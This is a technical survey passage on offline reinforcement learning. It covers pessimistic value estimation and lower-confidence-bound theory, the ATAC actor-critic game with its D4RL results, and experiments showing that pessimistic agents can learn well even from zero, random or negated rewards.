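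Newer work uses the behavior policy's value to correct the critic during offline training. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* replaces the one-step backup with an average over backups of different lengths, which use the logged rewards for several steps before relying on an estimate. The resulting values are those of a mixture policy that follows the behavior policy with probability $\lambda$ and the learned policy otherwise. A higher $\lambda$ makes the values depend less on actions outside the log, so a milder penalty is enough. The method, CPQL, beat one-step methods on D4RL and was much less sensitive to $\alpha$ than CQL. Its theorem guarantees that the mixture, but not the learned policy on its own, is at least as good as the behavior policy.

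Dong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, drop the general penalty. They argue that it cannot tell an unreliable action from a good one with few records, and that a network can spread the reduction to nearby actions that the log supports well. Their critic adds a correction that can be positive or negative:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow y(s,a)+\eta\,\big(Q^{\beta}(s,a)-Q(s,a)\big),$$

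where $Q^\beta$ is the estimated Q-function of the behavior policy and $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. When the updates settle, each value is a weighted average of the backup target and $Q^\beta$. With $\eta=0.25$, a target of 10 and a $Q^\beta$ of 6 give 9.2, while a $Q^\beta$ of 12 gives 10.4.

This moves estimates that are too high or too low toward $Q^\beta$, which the learner can estimate without backing up actions from outside the log. But $Q^\beta$ still depends on the logged outcomes of the first action. In the worked log, it would be 0.95 for C, because of the same two lucky rewards, and for D it would be another guess by a network. Dong and colleagues also keep the policy close to a diffusion model of the logged behavior, which adds protection against such actions.

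## Pessimism theory and adversarially trained actor-critic (ATAC)

Lower-confidence-bound (LCB) methods use the kind of uncertainty penalty that Buckman and colleagues recommended. These methods subtract from each estimate the largest error it is likely to contain, then choose the action with the highest remaining value. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the reverse of the optimism used in online learning. An online learner adds the same kind of quantity to its estimates so that it tries uncertain actions and learns from the results.

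For a single decision, a simple penalty is $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of records of the action. On the worked log it gives:

| Action | Estimate | Penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.105 | 0.395 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.354 | 0.246 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.707 | 0.243 |
| D | 1.2 | infinite | minus infinity |

LCB picks A, which is worth 0.500, the same as the old policy. It avoids C and D but also misses B, the best action. Multiplying the penalty by a constant doesn't help, because LCB picks C if the constant is below about 0.75 and A if it is above. The log has too few records of B. In larger logs with the same proportions and accurate averages, LCB would pick B from about 620 decisions onward. On the log of 100,000 decisions, LCB always picks B and earns 0.60, whereas the KL penalty with $\alpha=0.2$ and CQL with $\alpha=0.1$ both earned 0.512.

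### Why only the comparison policy's uncertainty matters

The main theorem about LCB methods has a very short proof when there is only one decision. Let $\hat r(a)$ be the average logged reward of action $a$ and $r(a)$ its true mean. Suppose the penalty $b(a)$ is at least as large as the error in $\hat r(a)$ for every action, and let $\hat a$ be the action that LCB chooses. Then for any other action $a$,

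$$r(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat r(\hat a)-b(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat r(a)-b(a)\;\ge\;r(a)-2b(a).$$

The outer inequalities hold because the penalties are at least as large as the estimation errors, and the middle one holds because $\hat a$ has the highest lower bound. LCB therefore loses at most $2b(a)$ relative to $a$. This bound does not depend on the uncertainty about the other actions, so many barely tried actions do not weaken the guarantee if the log covers one good action well.

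The penalty of $1/\sqrt n$ is slightly too small for this proof to apply to the worked log, because C's estimate is off by 0.85 and its penalty is only 0.707. For rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives penalties of $1.59/\sqrt n$ that cover all four errors with 95% probability. LCB still picks A with these penalties. The theorem then guarantees a loss of at most 0.34 relative to A. The bound relative to B is 1.13, which is vacuous because the loss can't exceed 1.

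Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extended the argument to tasks with many steps. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backward from the last step $H$. With $\hat V_{H+1}=0$, it computes

$$\hat Q_h(s,a)=\hat r_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P_h(s'|s,a)\,\hat V_{h+1}(s')-b_h(s,a),\qquad \hat V_h(s)=\max_a\hat Q_h(s,a),$$

where $\hat r_h$ and $\hat P_h$ are estimates from the log. The final policy $\hat\pi$ takes the maximizing action at each step.

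Suppose again that every penalty covers the error in its backup. No estimate $\hat V_h$ can then exceed the true value of $\hat\pi$, since each backup starts from a value that is not too high and subtracts at least its own error. It remains to limit how far the estimates can fall below the value of a comparison policy $\pi$. The maximum in $\hat V_h$ is at least as large as the average of $\hat Q_h$ over the actions of $\pi$. Each $\hat Q_h$ is at most $2b_h$ below the exact backup, once for the error and once for the subtraction. Therefore

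$$V^\pi_h(s)-\hat V_h(s)\;\le\;\mathbb E_{\pi}\Big[2b_h(s,a)+V^\pi_{h+1}(s')-\hat V_{h+1}(s')\Big].$$

Applying this inequality repeatedly up to the last step, and using the fact that $\hat\pi$ is worth at least its estimate, gives

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\pi}\big[b_h(s_h,a_h)\big],$$

where $J$ is the expected return. The expectation runs over the states and actions that the comparison policy visits. Take a ten-step task with rewards of at most 1, a penalty of $H/\sqrt n$, and a log with 40,000 records of each step along some good route. Each penalty on the route is 0.05, so the learned policy loses at most 1 out of a possible 10 relative to that route, however thin the data are elsewhere.

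Jin and colleagues also explain what goes wrong without the penalty by splitting any policy's loss into three parts. In the worked log, a greedy learner choosing among the logged actions picks C and loses 0.50 relative to B. Its overestimate of C adds 0.85, its error about B adds 0, and the apparent advantage of C over B subtracts 0.35. They call the first part "spurious correlation" because the learner uses the same lucky records both to estimate C and to choose it. A valid penalty makes this part zero or negative, but no method can remove the uncertainty about the best policy.

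Their theorem asks little about how people collected the data. Actions may follow any rule, even one that changed in response to earlier results, provided that rewards and next states came from the environment in question. For large problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features $\phi(s,a)$, the penalty is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)},$$

where $\Lambda$ adds up $\phi\phi^\top$ over the log, plus a small constant on the diagonal. The penalty is large when the log contains little in the direction of $\phi(s,a)$. If every state-action pair has its own feature, it reduces to roughly $1/\sqrt n$. Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and the horizon. Neural networks have no fixed features of this kind, so the theorem does not supply a penalty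 for them.

### How much data one good policy requires

The bounds in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* require the coverage coefficient $C^*$ to be finite only for the optimal policy, a condition called single-policy coverage.

The paper also shows that greedy learning can fail on a log that consists almost entirely of the best action. Suppose the best action always gives a reward of 0.5, while each of 20 others gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If the log contains each of those 20 actions once, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one of them received a reward of 1. The greedy learner then picks such an action, whose expected reward is 0.25. LCB subtracts $1/\sqrt n$ from each estimate, which lowers that action's estimate from 1 to 0, so it picks the best action.

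With $N$ records and a single decision, LCB's expected loss is at most on the order of $\sqrt{C^*/N}$, ignoring logarithms. For $S$ states and a discount factor $\gamma$, the paper proves a bound of

$$\sqrt{\frac{S\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^5N}}.$$

Its lower bound for all algorithms has $(1-\gamma)^3$ in the same place. At $\gamma=0.99$, that difference amounts to a factor of 10,000 in the data. Chen and colleagues credit Li and colleagues with the first exact answer across all sample sizes. According to *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026), a pessimistic method that plans in an estimated model needs about

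$$\frac{S\,C^*_{\text{clipped}}}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

records to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, where the clipped coefficient is a milder version of $C^*$. No method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. Another refinement replaces the penalty of $H/\sqrt n$ with one based on the variance of outcomes. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) explains that the older penalty is too cautious wherever an action's results are predictable.

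Imitation can need even less data when the log is nearly all expert behavior. With a single state, if the best action makes up more than half of the log, choosing the most common action fails with a probability that shrinks exponentially in $N$. No single setting of LCB achieves that speed and also keeps the $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ rate on more varied logs. Imitation loses this advantage when there are two or more states, because the experts' choices can make up most of the log overall but a minority in some state, where copying the most common action would be wrong no matter how much data arrived. With two or more states, LCB is nearly optimal for every $C^*$, even when $C^*$ is unknown.

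Single-policy coverage has also become the standard assumption in newer work. Many logs record only a final outcome, such as whether a patient survived. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) cites a 2025 result that converts such outcomes into rewards for each step. The amount of data this needs depends on coverage of single state-action pairs rather than whole trajectories, which greatly reduces it because trajectory coverage ratios multiply over steps, as importance weights do. For objectives that are not a simple sum of rewards, the paper finds that learning from outcomes may still be intractable.

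Behavior regularization can reduce the data requirement further when the penalty is part of the objective. For single decisions that depend on a context, *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for $f$-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) shows that a pessimistic method needs a number of records proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, rather than $1/\varepsilon^2$, to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best KL-penalized score. Single-policy coverage is sufficient and necessary for this rate. For divergences generated by a strongly convex function, such as chi-squared, the same rate requires neither pessimism nor any coverage condition. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) extends the faster rate to the KL divergence with its arguments reversed.

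These methods quickly approach the best policy under the penalty, but that policy may still be far from the best policy without the penalty, as with the KL penalty on the log of 100,000 decisions.

### Greedy and optimistic rules have the same worst case

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, questioned whether these theorems really favor pessimism. They studied a single decision with $k$ actions, and rules that choose the action with the highest value of

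$$\hat r(a)+\frac{c}{\sqrt{n(a)}}.$$

A negative $c$ gives LCB, zero gives the greedy rule, and a positive $c$ gives an optimistic rule that prefers uncertain actions. They proved that, when the record counts are fixed in advance, every rule in this family has nearly the same worst-case loss, as long as $c$ is not too far from zero. That loss is about $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of records for the least-tried action, and no algorithm can do much better.

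This is because the least tried action may be the best one. If C's true reward were 0.95, the value estimated from the log, the greedy rule would correctly choose C, and LCB would lose 0.45 by choosing A. The learner cannot tell from two records whether C's true reward is that high.

A finer standard would require an algorithm to do nearly as well on each problem as the best reasonable algorithm for that problem. Xiao and colleagues prove that no algorithm meets it, using two mirror-image problems with the same two actions. A rule that favors the first action has an exponentially small loss on one problem, and a rule that favors the second does equally well on the other. Both rules are sound in the worst case, but no single rule can match each of them on the problem where it does well.

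This does not contradict the earlier theorems, because the results cover different sets of problems. A bound on $C^*$ assumes that the log contains the best action reasonably often, whereas Xiao and colleagues let any action be the best one, however rarely it appears in the log. Using pessimism therefore means assuming that whoever produced the log tried some good actions. This assumption is sensible for a hospital's records but doubtful for the records of a policy that avoided all good actions.

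Xiao and colleagues do give two arguments in favor of LCB. It does well if at least one good action has many records, while an optimistic rule needs many records of all the actions worse than some good one, which is a much harder condition to meet. If a random five out of ten actions have plentiful data and the others have one record each, LCB has the better performance bound in at least 99.6% of cases. With two actions, the two rules may be equally likely to have the better bound. In simulations of actual performance, LCB also became the best rule on almost all problems as the number of actions grew.

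Their other argument instead compares each rule's loss with the error of someone who already knows which action is best and only has to estimate its value from the log. LCB's loss is at most a logarithmic factor larger than that error, whereas the greedy and optimistic rules can do far worse. LCB therefore performs well whenever the log contains good information about the best action.

### When coverage is not enough

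The bounds for finite state spaces grow with the number of states, so they are too loose to be useful for a robot that sees camera images. The robot has to choose its value function from a limited class, such as the functions a given network can represent. Ideally, it would be enough for this class to contain the true Q-function, a condition called realizability, and for the log to cover every policy.

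Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, proved that good data coverage and a function class containing the true value functions are not enough for sample-efficient learning, confirming a conjecture from 2019. They constructed a family of problems with two actions, a coverage coefficient of at most 16 for all policies, and only two candidate value functions, which include the exact Q-function of every policy. Any algorithm with fewer than about $S^{1/3}$ records, up to a constant, where $S$ is the number of states, still loses a fixed fraction of the largest possible return on some problem in the family. With $10^{30}$ states, that threshold is around ten billion records.

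The difficulty comes from "over-coverage", where the log includes states that no policy can reach. These states create false correlations with the states that matter. An online learner would never see the irrelevant states, but an offline learner cannot identify them because it almost never sees the same state twice.

A log collected by running real policies cannot contain unreachable states, but Foster and colleagues prove a similar result for such logs. In their construction, some states are common at certain steps and very unlikely at others, which is enough to mislead the learner. The number of records must then grow either as a power of the number of states or exponentially in the coverage coefficient or the horizon.

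Positive results avoid these barriers by making additional assumptions. The most common is completeness, which requires that applying the Bellman backup to any function in the class gives another function in the class. Adding a single function to the class can break this condition. Liu and colleagues list which combinations of assumptions suffice. With completeness and coverage of one good policy, learning is feasible if the class contains the Q-function of every candidate policy. If the class is only guaranteed to contain the optimal Q-function, learning is feasible for linear classes, but they prove that it is not feasible for general ones.

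*A Tutorial* (2025) gives an intuition for the difference. An actor-critic method evaluates many policies on the way to a good one, and errors accumulate if the class cannot represent their values. The tutorial leaves one case open. Its author suspects that coverage of one policy is enough if the class can represent every policy's values and the learner can use multi-step returns, which separate transitions do not provide.

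### Pessimism about the difference from the behavior policy

LCB's guarantee has a practical weakness in that it allows the new policy to perform worse than the old one. In the worked log, with the Hoeffding penalties, the allowed loss is up to 0.44, although keeping the old policy would lose nothing. LCB maximizes a cautious estimate of the new policy's return without comparing it with the old policy's return. Jiang and Xie give an example in which maximizing a cautious estimate of return leads to a different action from maximizing a cautious estimate of improvement over the old policy. Petrik and colleagues had already addressed this problem by comparing both policies within each plausible environment, but solving their formulation exactly was NP-hard.

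Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found a version that works with neural networks. Their method, ATAC, is a game between the actor and the critic. Let $d^\beta$ be the distribution of states and actions under the behavior policy $\beta$, and write $f(s,\pi)$ for the average of a critic $f$ over the actions of policy $\pi$. Two quantities define the game:

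$$L(\pi,f)=\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^\beta}\big[f(s,\pi)-f(s,a)\big],$$

$$E(\pi,f)=\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^\beta}\Big[\big(f(s,a)-r(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}f(s',\pi)\big)^2\Big].$$

$L$ is the critic's estimate of how much better the new policy's actions are than the logged ones, and $E$ measures how inconsistent the critic is with the logged rewards and transitions. For each policy $\pi$, the critic $f^\pi$ minimizes $L(\pi,f)+\lambda E(\pi,f)$, where the user chooses the weight $\lambda\ge0$. The resulting critic roughly fits the log but rates the new policy poorly against the one that produced the log. The actor chooses the policy that maximizes $L(\pi,f^\pi)$, which accounts for how the critic changes with the policy. This is a Stackelberg game, with the actor as leader and the critic as follower.

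A larger $\lambda$ makes the critic fit the data more closely and allows less pessimism. At $\lambda=0$ the rewards have no effect on the critic, and the actor's best response is to imitate the behavior policy.

### Why ATAC's policy is no worse than the behavior policy

The proof uses the performance-difference lemma, which expresses the gap between two policies' returns using only the states that one of them visits:

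$$J(\pi)-J(\beta)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^\beta}\big[Q^\pi(s,\pi)-Q^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

It holds because the values cancel along a trajectory of the behavior policy. At step $t$, the bracket equals $V^\pi(s_t)-r_t-\gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1})$ on average. When we multiply by $\gamma^t and sum over the steps, each value after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This leaves $V^\pi(s_0)$ minus the discounted rewards of the behavior policy, which is $J(\pi)-J(\beta)$ on average. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because $d^\beta$ rescales the discounted visits to add up to 1.

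Now suppose that data are unlimited, that the critic's class contains $Q^\pi$ for every candidate policy, and that the candidate policies include $\beta$. For any candidate $\pi$,

$$(1-\gamma)\big(J(\pi)-J(\beta)\big)=L(\pi,Q^\pi)=L(\pi,Q^\pi)+\lambda E(\pi,Q^\pi)\ge L(\pi,f^\pi)+\lambda E(\pi,f^\pi)\ge L(\pi,f^\pi).$$

The first equality is the lemma, and the second holds because the true Q-function has zero error on the data. The first inequality holds because $f^\pi$ minimizes the sum, and the second because $E$ is never negative. The actor's objective is therefore a lower bound on the true improvement, up to the factor $1-\gamma$.

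The behavior policy $\beta$ has $L(\beta,f)=0$ for every critic $f$, because the two terms in $L$ have the same average. The actor could have chosen $\beta$, so its best policy scores at least zero, and $J(\hat\pi)\ge J(\beta)$. This guarantee holds for every $\lambda\ge0$ and requires no coverage beyond the behavior policy's data. Matching the behavior policy is much easier than finding the best policy, so the guarantee does not conflict with the impossibility results.

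### What finite data add

With $N$ records, the guarantee weakens to

$$J(\beta)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}}+\frac{\lambda V_{\max}^2\,d}{(1-\gamma)N},$$

plus an error for imperfect optimization. Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, $d$ is the logarithm of the number of candidate critics times the number of candidate policies, divided by the permitted failure probability, and $\lesssim$ hides a constant. Both terms vanish with more data as long as $\lambda$ grows more slowly than $N$.

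The bound is loose, like the others in this field. With 5,000 candidate critics, 5,000 candidate policies and a failure probability of 5%, $d$ is about 20. If $\gamma=0.99$, rewards are at most 1, the log has a million records and the hidden constant is 1, then the first term alone is about 45, while the largest possible return is 100.

The worked log shows how $\lambda$ matters. If the critic can give each action any value from 0 to 1, the game has the solution

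$$\pi(a)=\beta(a)\big(1+\lambda(\hat r(a)-0.517)\big)$$

while all the probabilities stay positive. This is the policy from CQL's chi-squared objective with $\alpha=1/(2\lambda)$, since for a single decision the two methods' critics minimize the same loss, up to scale. The policy's true value is $0.500-0.0028\lambda$, so $\lambda=5$ gives 0.486 again. C's lucky rewards do more damage as $\lambda$ grows, just as the second term of the bound does. With accurate averages, the value would instead be $0.500+0.004\lambda$ up to $\lambda=2.5$, and would keep rising toward 0.60.

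ATAC and CQL differ more over many steps. CQL trains its actor on a pessimistic critic, but it has no single objective covering both actor and critic. Cheng and colleagues give this as the reason CQL lacks a guarantee similar to ATAC's.

ATAC can also compete with any policy that the logged data covers well, but this requires completeness and a suitable $\lambda$, proportional to $N^{2/3}$. The error then shrinks as $N^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as much data. Other pessimistic methods need only four times as much in theory, though the comparable ones are hard to run. The comparison with the behavior policy is easier because the critic's errors on the logged distribution appear on both sides and cancel, which they don't do for any other policy.

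### Experiments with ATAC

The practical version of ATAC trains two critics and an actor whose learning rate is a thousandth of theirs, so the critics can adjust almost fully to each change in the policy, as the game requires. The critics' error term gives equal weight to two errors. The first uses slowly updated copies of the critics to estimate the next state's value, as is usual, and the second uses the critic being trained. On a medium-replay Hopper dataset, training with only the first error diverged, while training with only the second was stable but produced a poor policy. Mixtures of the two were usually much better than either alone.

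Cheng and colleagues ran ATAC on D4RL, along with a version that is pessimistic about the policy's own return instead of the difference. They chose $\lambda$ for each log by testing policies in the simulator. The scores below average over three robots for the locomotion logs and over four tasks for the simulated hand:

| Logs | Behavior policy | ATAC | Absolute version | CQL | TD3+BC | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
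| Locomotion, medium | 48.9 | 76.2 | 73.7 | 68.5 | 74.0 | 64.0 |
| Locomotion, medium-replay | 18.9 | 81.0 | 79.7 | 42.5 | 33.3 | 70.9 |
| Locomotion, medium-expert | 70.5 | 107.0 | 63.7 | 90.7 | 103.7 | 95.9 |
| Hand, expert | 101.0 | 115.5 | 79.9 | 97.6 | – | – |
| Hand, human | 87.0 | 14.3 | 17.6 | 13.0 | – | 19.3 |

ATAC's lead over other methods is probably smaller than it looks. The scores for CQL, TD3+BC and IQL come from those methods' own papers, and Kostrikov and colleagues had already reported averages of at least 75 for all three on nine locomotion datasets. ATAC averages 88.0 on the nine datasets in the table, about the same as ReBRAC's later 88.5.

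The comparison with the absolute version is more informative because both use the same code. ATAC beat the behavior policy on all nine locomotion logs. The absolute version did worse than the behavior policy on three of them, including two medium-expert logs, even with $\lambda$ tuned separately for it. On one Hopper log, ATAC improved on the behavior policy for values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 10, while the absolute version did so only for a narrow range of values. This test used the best of nine saved policies from each run, so it is weaker evidence of how well the final policy performs.

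This robustness makes it possible to tune $\lambda$ without a simulator. A hospital could start at $\lambda=0$, where ATAC imitates current practice, and raise $\lambda$ in small steps until results stop improving. Each trial would still involve real patients, but if the theorem's conditions held, no trial policy should be much worse than current practice. Researchers have also trained ATAC on false rewards because of this guarantee.

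Those conditions seem to fail for the human demonstrations. On the pen-turning log, the demonstrators scored 207.8 and ATAC scored 53.1. No method in the comparison matched the demonstrators on any of the four tasks. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the candidate policies did not include the behavior policy, because people's actions can depend on earlier events as well as the current state. Doctors' decisions also depend on earlier events, so a hospital could not assume that this condition holds.

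Optimization is another limit. The theorem assumes a method for improving the actor that Cheng and colleagues know to be efficient only for linear critics with a particular form of policy. Even at $\lambda=0$, where ATAC performs imitation learning, it is harder to train than ordinary cloning.

Newer work uses the same kind of critic in other settings. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (2025) applies one to logs with corrupted records. Its critic gives a pessimistic value for the current policy as a whole, so it doesn't need a valid lower bound for every state-action pair. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) traces AsymRE, a training method for language models, to ATAC's game and shows that AsymRE's update contains an imitation term like the one in TD3+BC.

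## Offline reinforcement learning trained on wrong rewards

ATAC's guarantee applies to whatever rewards are in the log. If all the rewards are negated, the guarantee is that the learned policy will do at least as well as the behavior policy on the negated rewards, and therefore no better than it on the true rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained on negated rewards and often got policies that did far better than the behavior policies on the true rewards.

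"Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning" trained five algorithms on standard datasets after replacing the true rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negated rewards. Two of the algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, are provably pessimistic. PSPI is related to ATAC but is pessimistic about the new policy's own return instead of its improvement. The others were CQL, IQL and the decision transformer, which has no pessimism and predicts the action that should follow from a requested return. The study trained about 16,000 agents in total.

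### Scores on the simulated robots

For D4RL, they used five logs for each of three robots, and averaged every score over ten training runs. These are ATAC's scores on the true task, first averaged over each robot's five logs and then for four individual logs:

| Log | Cloning | True rewards | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, average | 49.6 | 81.4 | 79.9 | 78.2 | 74.3 |
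| Walker2d, average | 60.0 | 79.0 | 70.9 | 69.4 | 60.2 |
| HalfCheetah, average | 48.2 | 57.3 | 43.6 | 42.7 | 43.6 |
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 103.0 | 105.9 | 96.8 | 93.6 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On the medium Hopper log, ATAC scored higher when trained on any of the three wrong rewards than on the true ones. With each wrong reward, it scored roughly double the behavior policy's 44.3. Episodes last at most 1,000 steps, and under the behavior policy the robot fell after 457 on average. Under ATAC, it stayed upright for 808 steps with the true rewards and at least 997 with any of the wrong ones.

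HalfCheetah is different because it cannot fall, so every episode in its logs has the same length. Policies trained on the wrong rewards at best roughly matched behavior cloning on most HalfCheetah logs, and they did much worse on the medium-expert log.

The decision transformer's scores hardly changed with the rewards, probably because it doesn't explicitly maximize reward. CQL's scores seemed to change the most. Its average on the Walker2d logs was 75.4 with true rewards and 22.5 with zero rewards, and nearly all of the 22.5 came from the expert log.

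### Two ways the true objective got in

Another explanation for CQL's collapse is that Li and colleagues also removed the final transition of every fall from the data for the wrong-reward runs on Hopper and Walker2d. One reason was that D4RL stores only a placeholder for what follows a fall. They also needed falls to count as leaving the data, because otherwise an agent could have stayed within the data by lying on the ground.

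To separate the two changes, they removed the falls and kept the true rewards. ATAC and PSPI did about as well as before on average. CQL's Walker2d average dropped to 22.2, almost exactly its score with zero rewards, so the missing falls account for nearly all of the collapse. IQL's average dropped from 73.0 to 36.2, below the 58.8 it got with zero rewards. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) also found IQL and CQL sensitive to zero reward labels, and suggests that backups compound the errors. However, it measured rewards during training, which are weak evidence of how the final policies perform.

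Removing the falls reintroduced some knowledge of the task, because someone had to decide that falls should be avoided. Tuning reintroduced more, because Li and colleagues tried up to four settings for each log and each kind of reward and kept the one with the best true score in the simulator. With negated rewards, this procedure selected ATAC's most pessimistic setting on 11 of the 15 logs, compared with 4 of 15 with true rewards. Someone who had only the wrong rewards could not have tuned this way, so the scores show what the algorithms can do at a well-chosen level of pessimism.

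### Reaching, pushing and opening

The second group of tests used 15 tasks from Meta-World, a suite in which a simulated robot arm opens doors, presses buttons and moves objects. Each log had 10 trajectories from a hand-written controller and 100 from the same controller with heavy noise. The researchers measured success on goals that the logs did not contain.

Averaged over the 15 tasks, ATAC succeeded 73% of the time with true rewards, 72% with zero rewards and 71% with negated rewards. Behavior cloning also succeeded 71% of the time, so neither the rewards nor the algorithm made much difference on average. Results varied more on individual tasks. On the peg insertion task, behavior cloning succeeded in 58% of attempts, ATAC with true rewards in 82%, and ATAC with negated rewards in 92%. On the task of inserting an object by hand, ATAC's success rate fell from 80% with true rewards to 36%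 with zero rewards.

Li and colleagues also edited the Meta-World data. The original benchmark runs every episode to 500 steps, whether or not the arm succeeds. They ended episodes at success and marked the goal as a final state, which the algorithms treat as lasting forever. Failed attempts still ran to step 500. The researchers say the unedited data would generally lack the property that lets the algorithms learn well from wrong rewards.

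### The key and the lava

They explain that property with a small grid, in which an agent has 20 steps to reach a key without touching lava. The true reward is +1 for the key, −1 for lava and −0.01 for any other move. The log has 500 episodes. In 100 of them, the agent takes the best route to the key and stays there. In the other 400, it walks into the lava, and the recording stops.

Behavior cloning copies the more common route and ends in the lava, with a return of −1.19. Jin and colleagues' pessimistic value iteration reaches the key and earns 0.92, the highest possible return, whether it is trained on the true rewards or on any of the three wrong ones.

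The algorithm gives a state a very low value at any step where the log does not contain it. When an episode stops early, the log has no record of what came next, so the next state gets a very low value. When all rewards are zero, the lava route therefore ends in a very low value and the key route ends in zero, so the agent goes to the key.

With negated rewards, the agent avoids the lava only if the value assigned to unrecorded states is low enough to outweigh the reward for entering it. Suppose the lava comes on the third move, and leave out the algorithm's extra penalty for scarce records. On the lava route, the agent collects 0.02 for two ordinary moves and 1 for the lava. The researchers set the value of unrecorded states to one less than the lowest possible return, which makes it −2 here, so the lava route is worth −0.98. The key route is worth −0.92, with 0.08 for eight ordinary moves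 and −1 for the key, so the agent still prefers the key. If unrecorded states were worth −1, the lava route would be worth 0.02 and the agent would walk into the lava.

The cut-off recordings matter as much as the pessimism. If recording had continued while the agent sat in the lava, the data would have covered both routes for all 20 steps, and with zero rewards the agent would have had no reason to prefer the key.

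Hopper's logs have the same structure. A fall ends the episode, so the robot hopped well in the long trajectories. In the medium log, a trajectory's score is almost proportional to its length. A policy must hop well to stay in the data for 1,000 steps, whatever the rewards are. Cloning doesn't account for this because it imitates one step at a time, and an action that is common in the log can still lead to a fall later.

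### The hidden constraint

Li and colleagues call this incentive to stay within the data a "survival instinct", and they express it as a constraint. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of state-action pairs behind the log, let $\tilde r$ be the logged reward, right or wrong, and let $c_\mu(s,a)$ be 1 where $\mu(s,a)=0$ and 0 elsewhere. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\tilde r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,c_\mu(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le 0,$$

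although nobody wrote the constraint into it.

The proof uses the fact that a pessimistic algorithm's policy must do well under every reward function that matches the logged rewards on recorded state-action pairs, including functions that are very low on all other pairs. One such function equals $\tilde r$ on recorded pairs and gives a large penalty on all others. A policy that often visited unrecorded pairs would do badly under this function, so the algorithm cannot choose it. In a task of $H$ steps with rewards between −1 and 1, a penalty of $2H+1$ is enough, because visiting unrecorded pairs can never gain more than $2H$. For the 20-step grid, the penalty is 41.

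The constraint helps only if the policies that satisfy it are good. Li and colleagues call the data $1/\epsilon$-positively biased for a set of possible rewards if, for every reward in the set, every solution to the problem above has a true return within $\epsilon$ of the best. (Approximate solutions may lose a little more.) The main theorem shows that the learned policy then loses at most about $\epsilon$ on the true task and has only a small chance of ever leaving the data. Both results hold up to an error that shrinks with more data and stronger pessimism.

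Data from an optimal policy is infinitely biased in this sense, because following that policy is the only way to stay within the data. This explains why every algorithm reached expert level on the Walker2d and HalfCheetah expert datasets with every reward. If the expert occasionally takes a bad action, the data loses this property because a wrong reward can favor that action, though this would barely affect imitation learning.

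Offline learning is therefore "doubly robust", meaning that if the log covers the best policy, either correct rewards or positively biased data are enough to learn a near-optimal policy. It also follows that if the log contains only safe states and some safe policy can stay within it, the learned policy will very probably visit only safe states.

The proofs assume finitely many states and cover ATAC, PSPI and several methods that penalize state-action pairs with few records or plan in an estimated model. They do not cover IQL or CQL, and they do not account for the difficulty of finding a policy that stays within the data.

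### Does safe data give safe behavior?

Li and colleagues tested the second consequence on 16 datasets from Safety Gymnasium, in which simulated robots and cars do tasks while avoiding hazards. Each transition has a cost, which is positive when the agent does something unsafe. The researchers deleted every transition with a positive cost and ran ATAC and PSPI on the rest. They compared the results with those of the best specialized safe-learning algorithm for each task, which was trained on all the data and was given the cost limit.

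By the benchmark's standard, ATAC was safe on 9 of the 16 tasks, PSPI on 6 and the specialized algorithms on 7. That is a good result for such a simple filter. On each of the four tasks that involve driving in a circle, however, ATAC's costs were 2.8 to 6 times the limit and higher than those of the specialized algorithms.

The benchmark's safety standard is also much weaker than the theorem's conclusion. An agent counts as safe if its total cost is at most 34.29. The filtered logs contained no cost, so a policy that stayed within them should have had a cost of about zero. ATAC's lowest cost was 0.51 of the limit, or about 17, so even its safest policy kept entering situations that the researchers had removed from the data.

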